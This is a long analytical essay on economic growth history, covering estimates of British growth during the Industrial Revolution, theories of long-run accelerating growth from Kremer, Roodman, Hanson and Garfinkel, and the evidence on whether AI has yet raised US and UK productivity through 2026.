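Averages between chosen dates can mislead if one of the dates falls in a boom or a slump. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, instead estimated the trend from every year between 1270 and 1913. They took the logarithm of GDP per person, so that steady growth appears as a straight line, and fitted connected straight lines whose slopes could change at a few dates:

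log of GDP per person = a + b × year + c₁ × (years since break 1) + c₂ × (years since break 2) + … + deviation

Each c is the change in trend growth at a break and is multiplied by zero before that break. Trend growth starts at 0.03 per cent a year, rises by 0.82 points in 1663, falls by 0.57 points in 1707 and rises by 0.76 points in 1822. In the model, deviations from the trend line can persist for a few years before output returns to it.

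| Period | Trend growth in GDP per person (% a year) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

The trend before 1663 excludes the years of the Black Death, which permanently raised GDP per person by 36 per cent because far fewer people shared the same land.

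British trend growth rose by only 0.76 percentage points in 1822, about as much as the recent rise in US labour productivity growth that Syverson reports. But the British rate nearly quadrupled and stayed higher for 90 years, while the US rate has risen by about half and for only a few years.

The narrow intervals make the estimates look more certain than they are. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, guided by the 2015 book's account of the period, then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. The intervals don't account for possible errors in those dates or in the underlying GDP estimates. When Crafts and Mills let trend growth change gradually instead, the standard errors rose to about 0.8 percentage points, and growth did not differ significantly between any two periods. Another team allowed only two breaks and put them in 1582 and 1853.

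The date of the acceleration also depends on the series. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth in total GDP rose from 0.60 to 2.04 per cent a year in 1781, four decades before the break in GDP per person. Growth in industrial output rose even more, from 0.67 to 2.66 per cent, and peaked at about 3 per cent in 1842. Rapid population growth explains why total output could accelerate so long before output per person did.

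### Why famous inventions moved the total so little

An industry's effect on national productivity depends on its size and how fast it improves. Suppose an industry produces 10 per cent of output and gets 5 per cent more each year from the same labour and capital, while the rest of the economy doesn't improve. Productivity in that industry will quadruple in less than 30 years, but national productivity will grow by only 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 per cent a year. To add 2 percentage points to national growth, the industry would have to improve by 20 per cent a year.

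The industry's contribution to national growth need not rise as the industry gets bigger, because competition usually lowers an industry's prices as it becomes more productive. If prices fall as fast as productivity rises, the industry's share of spending stays at 10 per cent. National growth then stays at 0.5 per cent a year if statisticians update their prices every year. If they keep using the first year's prices, the industry's share of output rises from 10 to 32 per cent over 30 years, and national growth averages almost 1 per cent a year.

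According to Broadberry, industry's share of British GDP fell from 41 per cent in 1700 to 33 per cent in 1801, partly because technical progress made industrial goods cheaper. In 1801 agriculture still produced 31 per cent of GDP and services 36 per cent. By 1841 industry's share had recovered only to 36 per cent.

Cotton and iron were only part of industry, and many trades still worked much as they had before. Between 1801 and 1851, output per worker grew by 1.23 per cent a year in industry as a whole, 0.71 per cent in services and 0.10 per cent in agriculture. Industry made up about a third of GDP and contributed roughly 0.4 percentage points of the national rate of 0.74 per cent. Steam power spread slowly and added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

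Workers moving from farms to workshops can also raise national output per worker, even if neither farms nor workshops improve, but this movement had largely happened by the mid-eighteenth century. Antràs and Voth wrote in 2000 that it made the Industrial Revolution revolutionary. In later estimates given by Broadberry, however, agriculture's share of the workforce had already fallen from 58 per cent in 1522 to 37 per cent in 1759, and it fell only another five points by 1801.

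### Critics of the gradual view

Antràs and Voth survey the main objections to the Crafts–Harley estimates. Some critics thought the estimates gave industries the wrong weights. Julian Hoppit pointed out that the weights depend on how much value each industry added, and there is little evidence about that. R. V. Jackson gave fast-growing industries more weight and found that industrial growth picked up in the 1780s, decades earlier than Crafts and Harley had thought. Jackson's index isn't very different from theirs overall, and they accepted it as a possible reading of the data.

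Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue that Crafts and Harley had underestimated cotton output. National growth was markedly faster by his figures than by theirs. Crafts and Harley defended their estimates, and most specialists sided with them.

Peter Temin tested the gradual view against Britain's trade patterns. He argued that if productivity had grown only in cotton and iron, Britain should have specialised in those goods and imported most other manufactures. But Britain kept exporting most of those other manufactures, so Temin concluded that many industries must have improved. Crafts and Harley replied that his prediction came from a very simple model, and a more flexible one could reproduce Britain's trade with progress in only a few industries. Temin's evidence is more about how widely progress spread than how fast the economy grew. Small improvements in many trades could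 have kept their exports competitive while adding only a few tenths of a percentage point to national growth.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected to judging the Industrial Revolution by national totals. They thought the revolutionary changes were in population, in how firms organised work, in the specialisation of regions, and in the work of women and children. Slow GDP growth is consistent with these changes, since cotton could have transformed Lancashire while the national average barely moved. Berg and Hudson also distrusted TFP estimates that assume constant returns to scale.

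### Evidence from wages, rents and interest

All output becomes somebody's income, so it's possible to estimate productivity growth without measuring output. If workers, landowners and owners of capital all receive more in real terms for each unit of what they supply, the economy must be getting more output from its inputs. Antràs and Voth used this method to check the Crafts–Harley figures:

TFP growth = 0.35 × growth in the return on capital + 0.5 × growth in wages + 0.15 × growth in land rents

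The weights are each input's share of national income, and the growth rates are adjusted for inflation. For 1801–31 the sum is 0.35 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.49 per cent a year. The same calculation gives 0.12 per cent a year for 1770–1801 and 0.56 per cent for 1831–60.

These figures are close to Crafts and Harley's estimates that include land, which are 0.19 per cent for 1760–1800 and 0.50 per cent for 1801–31. They are higher than the 0.19 per cent that Crafts later found for 1800–30, partly because that estimate leaves out land. Adding land, using Antràs and Voth's weights and an earlier estimate that land in use grew by 0.4 per cent a year, would raise Crafts's later figure to 0.34 per cent.

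The result for each period depends heavily on the choice of price index. Antràs and Voth preferred Feinstein's index of consumer prices. When they tried wholesale prices, TFP fell by 0.70 per cent a year in 1770–1801 and rose by 1.66 per cent a year in 1801–31, faster than in Feinstein's old estimate. Wholesale prices rose much more steeply than consumer prices before 1801 and fell more steeply between 1801 and 1831. Over the two periods together, TFP growth averages about 0.5 per cent a year with wholesale prices and 0.3 with consumer prices. Productivity therefore grew slowly over the 60 years on either index, but how much it accelerated after 1800 is less certain.

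Gregory Clark estimated GDP from incomes by adding up wages, rents and returns on capital. In his series, English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. If that is right, growth began much more abruptly than in the output figures, although Clark finds slow growth from about 1600.

Broadberry objects that Clark assumed people always worked the same number of days a year. Most surviving wage records give pay by the day. If people worked more days, their yearly income could rise while their daily wage stayed the same. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared daily wages with the pay of workers on annual contracts and found that the working year lengthened considerably between the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution.

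This is a good reason to prefer the output series for GDP per person, but it also means that some of the growth came from people working more days. In growth accounts that Broadberry reports, GDP per person rose by 0.34 per cent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, and longer working years contributed 0.08 percentage points of that. Days worked per person have a weight of 0.4 in these accounts, so they must have risen by 0.2 per cent a year. Output per day worked therefore grew by only about 0.14 per cent a year.

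### Did productivity growth begin around 1600?

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, final journal version 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson inferred changes in productivity by comparing wages with population. Before industrialisation, wages fell when population rose, because more people had to work the same land. In 1630 both wages and population in England were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Wages had risen as plague killed half the population, then fallen back along the same curve as the population recovered, which suggests that productivity had not changed. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level that this curve predicted for the population.

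To measure these shifts, Bouscasse and colleagues first estimated how strongly population affected wages. They used the Black Death, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to the economy, and found that a 1 per cent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 per cent. In the simplest version of their model, productivity growth is therefore wage growth plus 0.7 times population growth. Fast population growth could explain why real wages hardly rose in the late eighteenth century despite the new technology.

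Their full model gives zero productivity growth before 1600, 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. The last two rates are about 0.2 and 0.5 per cent a year, close to the estimates from output and from incomes. The starting date is less certain than the abstract suggests. In the simple version of the model, 1600 is the most likely date, but there is a 27 per cent chance that growth began after 1680.

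The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats capital and land. If the model leaves out capital and holds the importance of land fixed, productivity grows by 19 per cent a decade after 1810, or about 1.8 per cent a year. Bouscasse and colleagues think this is far too high, because coal was making the economy less dependent on land. Coal takes up much less land than firewood and fodder for working animals, and by 1850 it supplied 92 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales, up from half in 1700. Once the model includes capital and allows land to matter less, most of the apparent jump in productivity disappears. But replacing firewood and horses with coal and steam engines was itself a change in technology, so the lower figure leaves out part of what people usually mean by the Industrial Revolution.

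## Whether growth has been speeding up throughout history

Researchers have interpreted Britain's acceleration as part of a speeding-up that has gone on for thousands of years, as one of a few separate jumps, and as the only change of its kind. The interpretation affects what to expect from AI. If growth has always sped up as the economy got bigger, another acceleration would be normal. If growth jumps between steady rates, another jump could come, but there are very few past ones to judge by. If there was only one transition, there is little historical reason to expect a second.

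### More people, more ideas

The best-known case for continuous acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but they can both use its design. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can benefit from all of them. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population:

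growth rate of technology = research productivity per person × population

The other half of the argument comes from Thomas Malthus. When most people live near subsistence, better technology doesn't make them richer for long, because population grows until income is back where it was. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. More people then have more ideas, so population grows faster the larger it gets.

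Kremer tested this using estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year between AD 1 and 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 per cent a year. Across the whole series, population growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people.

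That correlation could have other causes, so Kremer also looked for places that had to rely on their own ideas. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut several regions off from each other for around 10,000 years. Larger regions had room for more people at the start, so they should have developed faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
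| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

Their technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times.

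This is the most persuasive evidence for the feedback, because it doesn't depend on exact population figures for the distant past. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in ways other than size, such as land quality. The simple version of the model also greatly underestimates population density in the Americas. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it implied only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate in the table.

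### A curve that reaches infinity

The same idea can be written for total output, Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant. If b is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, a pattern often called hyperbolic growth. For example, when b is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simplest model for population.

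Hyperbolic growth has a strange consequence. Moving all the Y terms to one side gives Y^(−1−b) dY = a dt. Integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily and hits zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b). Y^(−b) can only reach zero if Y becomes infinite. Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate,

years until output is infinite = 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate)

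If an economy is initially growing at 4 per cent a year and b = 0.5, its output would become infinite in 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years. After 25 years, output would be 4 times as large and growing at 8 per cent. After another 12.5 years, it would be 16 times as large and growing at 16 per cent. Each halving of the remaining time multiplies output by four and doubles the growth rate. With steady growth of 4 per cent, output would be only about 7 times as large after the full 50 years.

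In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Long before that date, the feedback stopped working as the curve required. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Output has stayed closer to the curve. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to the equation so that a plague or war would affect all later output. His best estimate of b was 0.55. Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

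Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, he points out that new inventions take time to spread and that the economy depends on limited flows of energy. He takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could either rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

When Roodman raises or lowers the early figures to allow for error, the predicted date moves only to 2043 or 2050. It is much more sensitive to recent growth. With data only up to 2000, the same method gives 2031, so adding 19 more years of data made the predicted date 16 years later.

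The table shows why by comparing growth rates in Maddison's tables with those of a smooth curve that has b = 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047. The last row uses Roodman's figures, in which world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

| Period | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
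| 1820–70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.18 | 2.11 |
| 1913–50 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| 1950–73 | 2.16 | 4.90 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| 2000–19 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Roodman's graph of output levels looks almost perfectly straight because its logarithmic scales make a factor of two look small. The growth rates fit his curve much less well. The slowdown after 1973 was not in itself a departure from the curve, because growth during the postwar boom had been far above it. Growth fell short later, when the curve implied that it would take off again, reaching about 6.5 per cent a year by 2019.

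Roodman's own test finds the same pattern. He fitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next estimate fell within the range it predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. The four estimates since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that the model leaves a lot out, and that nobody can yet tell whether the recent shortfall is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

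### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that growth was roughly steady for long periods and then jumped. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world output over two million years as a combination of a few economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A faster-growing economy starts out too small to notice but eventually outgrows the old one and determines the overall growth rate.

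Hanson combined these modes in two ways. The simpler model adds them up. His preferred model also lets an old and a new mode complement or substitute for each other, which makes the transition between them slower or more sudden.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

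The simpler model also needs an extra growth mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual to model as a single jump.

In Hanson's preferred model, the world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson estimates several possible dates for this change by assuming that industry will last through as many doublings as earlier modes did. Two of the dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper, and the others run from 2067 to 2120. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

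That caution is justified because the series contains just two transitions between human economies. Hanson adds a third data point by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His models have an average error of under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola, but they have eight adjustable numbers, so we should expect them to fit better.

Recent growth also fits the preferred model poorly. The model's doubling time is 6.3 years, but output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the gap by saying that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition. In the model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when growth would be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. But world output grew by 3.7 per cent a year in 2000–19. Part of this difference comes from Hanson's data, which add an extra quadrupling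 of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to explain the whole difference.

The simpler model's 15-year doubling time implies steady growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. Actual growth is closer to that rate, and the model doesn't require the rate to keep rising.

### One transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the evidence for anything beyond a single modern acceleration is very weak. He agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that this continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

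Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data that stop in 1700, before industrialisation could affect them. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady growth (b = 0) and falls well short of Kremer's value of 1. But Roodman pointed out in reply that output still reaches infinity for any b above zero. His own estimate of 0.55 is only just outside the interval, so this regression does little to rule out slower acceleration.

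The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a model with separate eras has more free parameters than a single curve, and so needs stronger evidence. He added that growth sped up continuously after 1500, the only period with fairly good data. Garfinkel answered that a transition spread over a few centuries would look the same. Population growth after 1500 also had an unusual cause, because potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers elsewhere feed more people.

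Garfinkel argues for a transition on the grounds that farming and industrial economies work so differently. Before industrialisation, energy came mostly from plants and animals, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and that the new industries then supported more invention. This is a plausible account of how such changes could be linked in Britain, though it doesn't show that growth had been steady before.

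The strongest evidence for a single transition is the steady growth that followed it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth in the United States, the frontier economy, at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a graph by Jones in which US income per person falls below a 2 per cent trend line in the Depression, rebounds during and after the Second World War, and otherwise stays close to the line.

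Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate, though it might have fallen without them. If growth generally sped up in advanced economies, some acceleration should have been visible over that period.

This reading also best fits the slowdown in world growth since the 1970s, because it implies that growth will fall as countries finish catching up, as Western Europe and Japan did. Roodman's model also fits income per person badly, because income changed very little for a long time and then rose suddenly. When he fitted it to world income per person or to French income, income in the typical simulation reached infinity by 6600 BC.

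Nobody has a good theory of why growth should be constant. Economists usually model steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Roodman points out that models in which output can be invested in technology, as well as in people and equipment, almost never settle at a steady growth rate. The US growth rate hasn't been perfectly steady either, since it fell after 1990.

### Did falling population growth break the feedback?

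Supporters of continuous acceleration say it stopped because richer people now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to extra people to have ideas. Kremer's full 1993 model already included this explanation. It allowed families to have fewer children once incomes were high, and it predicted that population growth would eventually fall as technology made people richer.

The explanation also requires new ideas to get harder to find. Otherwise a constant population would be enough to keep technology growing at a constant rate, and a growing one would speed it up. Building on work by Jones, Kremer wrote a more general equation:

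growth rate of technology = constant × population^1.2 ÷ technology^0.6

Kremer chose the exponents 1.2 and 0.6 to fit both the early population figures and modern growth. As technology advances, the same number of people improve it by a smaller percentage each year, so its growth rate can only stay constant if population keeps growing. The rate is constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means 1.2 × population growth = 0.6 × technology growth, so technology grows twice as fast as population. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent, and if population growth falls to 0.5 per cent, technology growth eventually falls to 1 per cent. The same equation produces accelerating growth if better technology makes population grow faster, as it did when most people were poor.

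Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models of this kind make the lack of acceleration since 1880 unsurprising. But in Maddison's tables, US growth in income per person stayed near 2 per cent even though world population growth more than doubled between 1870–1913 and 1950–73. This is consistent with the model if technology growth responds slowly, or if most of the extra people lived in countries too poor to do much research. Both explanations are plausible, but allowing for them makes the theory harder to test.

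AI could restore the feedback if machines can do what researchers do. More output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this argument to reconcile 10,000 years of acceleration with 150 years of constant growth at the frontier. The new feedback could also run faster than the old one, because people take decades to raise and factories could build computers much faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population couldn't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility.

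The argument depends on how much of the work machines can take over. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks will hold growth back, however cheap the rest becomes. Jones calls these tasks "weak links" and gives computing as an example. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

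Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the case for AI accelerating growth doesn't require past growth to follow a smooth curve. In most standard growth models, automating both research and the production of goods would cause explosive growth. Historical evidence that this mechanism has worked before can make it more believable, but the case depends mainly on what AI can do.

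### What the data cannot decide

A fairly small error in one early population figure can make growth appear to speed up when it actually slowed. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent after it. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, 50 per cent more than Kremer lists, growth would fall from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. Roodman's analysis allows for an error of 75 per cent either way in that year's figure, so nobody can say whether growth was speeding up during the farming era.

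Better methods can't make up for this. Garfinkel looked at studies that estimate past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These studies often show bursts of growth around the time intensive farming began, which would favour the view that growth rose in separate jumps. Christiano doubts that they can be trusted for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Garfinkel put the chance that they are useless for this question at about one in three.

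The early record therefore can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, rose in a series of steps, or made a single transition after a long period of slow, irregular growth. Even proof that growth came in steps wouldn't settle whether another step is coming. Roodman accepts that growth may have risen in episodes and puts significant weight on the possibility that they are all over. But he notes that if Hanson's pattern continued, each new mode would come sooner and grow faster than the last, which also leads towards infinity.

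The data since 1973 are much better, and although they span only a few decades, they cover about two doublings of world output, compared with little more than one between the years 1 and 1500. With b at 0.55, two doublings should have roughly doubled the growth rate, but it came nowhere near doubling. This is good evidence that world economic growth was no longer speeding up by 2019. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could replace researchers, because they couldn't do so for nearly all of that period.

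## The case that AI has not yet raised measured growth

US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, though hardly faster than its average since 1947. World growth hasn't risen. The table gives the latest official figures. Those for US output per hour cover nonfarm businesses.

| Measure | Period | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | 1947 to third quarter of 2026, yearly average | 2.2 |
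| | Late 2007 to late 2019, yearly average | 1.5 |
| | Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026, yearly average | 2.3 |
| | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 2.4 |
| | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9 |
| US total factor productivity (TFP) | 1987–2025, yearly average | 0.9 |
| | 2007–19, yearly average | 0.6 |
| | 2019–25, yearly average | 1.0 |
| | 2024 | 1.5 |
| | 2025 | 0.8 |
| UK output per hour | 2019 to third quarter of 2026, yearly average | 1.2 |
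| | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 2.5 |
| World GDP | 2024 | 3.3 |
| | 2025 | 3.5 |
| | 2026, forecast | 3.1 |
| | 2027, forecast | 3.4 |

The US figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The UK figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), with the yearly average calculated from its total since 2019. The world figures are from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The 2024 figure is in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025), and the rest are reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

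US output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The first estimate was 3.6 per cent. Quarterly rates vary widely, and two quarters earlier the rate was 0.8 per cent. Over the full year output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent, about the same as its average since late 2019.

Other US productivity series for the same twelve months differ widely. Output per hour rose by 5.0 per cent in non-financial corporations and fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. Neither is a good substitute for the headline figure, because the first leaves out banks and unincorporated businesses, and the BLS measures manufacturing output by a different method.

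The UK figures depend even more on method. In November 2026 the ONS changed how it estimates hours worked, and output per hour is now 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level. On the old method it is only 3.4 per cent above, or about 0.5 per cent a year. Both methods use the same output figures, so the change in estimated hours alone adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth, nearly as much as the US pickup of 0.8 points.

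### When the US pickup began

A large part of the rise in US output per hour since 2019 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.1 per cent a year between the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2026, but at 1.4 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2021. These rates imply that output per hour rose by about 6 per cent in the first 15 months and by about 7 per cent in the following five years.

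Much of that early jump came from a change in who was working. Suppose half of all hours are in restaurants, which produce $30 an hour, and half are in offices, which produce $70. Average output is $50 an hour. If restaurants cut a third of their hours, the average rises to $54, an increase of 8 per cent, although nobody has become more productive. Something like this happened in 2020, when firms shed less-skilled workers. The BLS's index of labour composition, which tracks the age, education and sex of the workforce, normally grows by about 0.5 per cent a year. It grew by 2.8 per cent in 2020 and fell by 0.8 per cent in 2021.

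Output per hour has grown by 1.4 per cent a year since early 2021, no faster than the 1.5 per cent of 2007–19, so measuring from that date shows no speed-up for AI to explain. However, that start date understates growth. Many low-paid services were still closed in early 2021, which temporarily raised average output per hour, and the average was bound to fall as they reopened. Syverson's start date of mid-2022 gives 2.2 per cent a year, but it overstates growth because output per hour had just fallen. Starting in late 2019 avoids both problems, though the average then includes three years before ChatGPT was released.

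Economists at the US central bank also think the recent pickup in productivity growth "likely reflects factors that predated the diffusion" of generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, and judged AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far. The Federal Reserve Board published the paper in November 2026 as a staff discussion paper, so it doesn't represent the Board's own view. Carollo and colleagues completed most of the analysis in June, before any third-quarter data existed.

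They think AI has all the marks of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They also expect productivity growth to rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use it. So far, however, the effects they find are mostly outside productivity: a surge in data-centre investment, higher prices for memory chips and software, and some loss of work for people early in their careers.

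The evidence on young workers matters for productivity because a firm that produces as much with fewer hires has raised its output per hour. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Federal Reserve paper by Carollo and colleagues cites a study of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 16 per cent relative to older workers in the same jobs and to people in less exposed ones, mainly because firms hired less. These occupations make up a fairly small part of total employment, so even a fall of this size barely changes the national figures.

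The timing argument shows that generative AI cannot have caused the whole pickup, but AI could still be contributing now. Suppose that job changes after the pandemic added 0.8 points to annual growth until 2023 and only 0.4 points afterwards, while AI added nothing until 2023 and 0.4 points afterwards. Growth would be the same in both periods, so AI's contribution would not be visible in the growth rate. Whether this has happened depends on what the other causes were and how quickly they faded.

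Some economists already see AI's effect in the aggregate data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, the economist Alex Imas at first judged that the gains found in studies of individual tasks had not reached the aggregate data. Imas changed that assessment in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official figures. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) examines an industry where one would expect AI's effects to appear first. Since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

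That is better evidence of an effect from AI than the national average, because it matches who uses AI most. But a single industry, such as cotton in the Industrial Revolution, can raise the national growth rate only in proportion to its size.

### Other explanations for the pickup

In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reminded the audience that productivity growth is a broader topic than AI. Several changes in the US economy after 2019 could have raised output per hour without AI.

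In late 2021 about 3 per cent of American employees quit each month, compared with 2.3 per cent before the pandemic. People who quit usually go to better-paid jobs, which tend to be at more productive firms. If average output is $50 an hour, and 1 per cent of all hours move from firms producing $40 an hour to firms producing $60, the average rises by 20 cents, or 0.4 per cent. That is half of one year's pickup in productivity growth. But each move raises output only once, so growth stays higher only while an unusual number of people keep moving. By 2025 the quit rate had fallen to about 2 per cent, below its pre-pandemic level.

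People also started more businesses. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to form a business in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021. Most never led to a firm with employees. The firms that succeed draw customers and staff from less productive competitors as they grow, which takes years, so this explanation fits the later years better than job switching does. Its effect is harder to measure, because an application contains no information about how productive the firm will be.

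Investment explains part of the pickup directly. Capital per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year in 2019–25, up from 1.8 per cent in 2007–19. Some of this capital was software, and Indeed Hiring Lab notes that software investment grew by 11.1 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than any other kind. The BLS has used software investment as a proxy for AI adoption, but it is a poor proxy for generative AI because most firms could not have bought any until three of those five years had passed.

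Remote work could have raised output per hour by giving firms a wider choice of staff or by letting people concentrate better. It could also have inflated the figures if people spent some of the time they saved on commuting doing unrecorded work, because their extra output would be counted but their extra hours would not. The BLS uses a household survey to add off-the-clock hours, but the adjustment depends on people reporting them. If a quarter of employees each worked two unrecorded hours on top of a 40-hour week, true hours would be about 1.25 per cent higher than the official count. Unrecorded hours can explain a jump in measured output per hour when offices closed in 2020, but they can explain continuing growth only if they increase every year.

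The Productivity Institute raises a similar possibility about immigrants whose work official statistics miss. GDP would include their output, but the count of hours worked would omit their hours. If uncounted work added 0.2 per cent to true hours each year, measured productivity growth would be 0.2 percentage points too high.

The business cycle can also raise productivity temporarily. Firms tend to keep more staff than they need when sales are weak, then produce more with the same people when demand returns. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent with no change in hours worked. That is consistent with AI making workers more productive, but also with firms temporarily getting more work out of their existing staff.

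The baseline for the pickup, the slow period from 2007 to 2019, includes a financial crisis and a long, weak recovery, and the average since late 2019 covers a cycle that hasn't yet ended. A return to 2.2 per cent, the average productivity growth since 1947, would account for 0.7 of the 0.8 percentage points of pickup. But productivity growth has no natural rate to which it must return, so the pickup would still need a cause.

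These explanations are strongest for 2020–22, when the mix of workers, the wave of quitting and the move to remote work had their largest effects. Some of these changes have since reversed, yet growth in output per hour reached 3.0 per cent in 2024 and stayed above 2 per cent in 2025 and 2026. New firms, investment and the business cycle may be enough to explain this later growth, though it is also where AI could have contributed most.

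### Total factor productivity has been weaker

Growth in output per hour was 0.7 percentage points faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output produced from a given amount of inputs, accounted for 0.4 points of that, or a little over half. Most of the rest came from giving workers more capital, since labour composition improved at the same rate in both periods.

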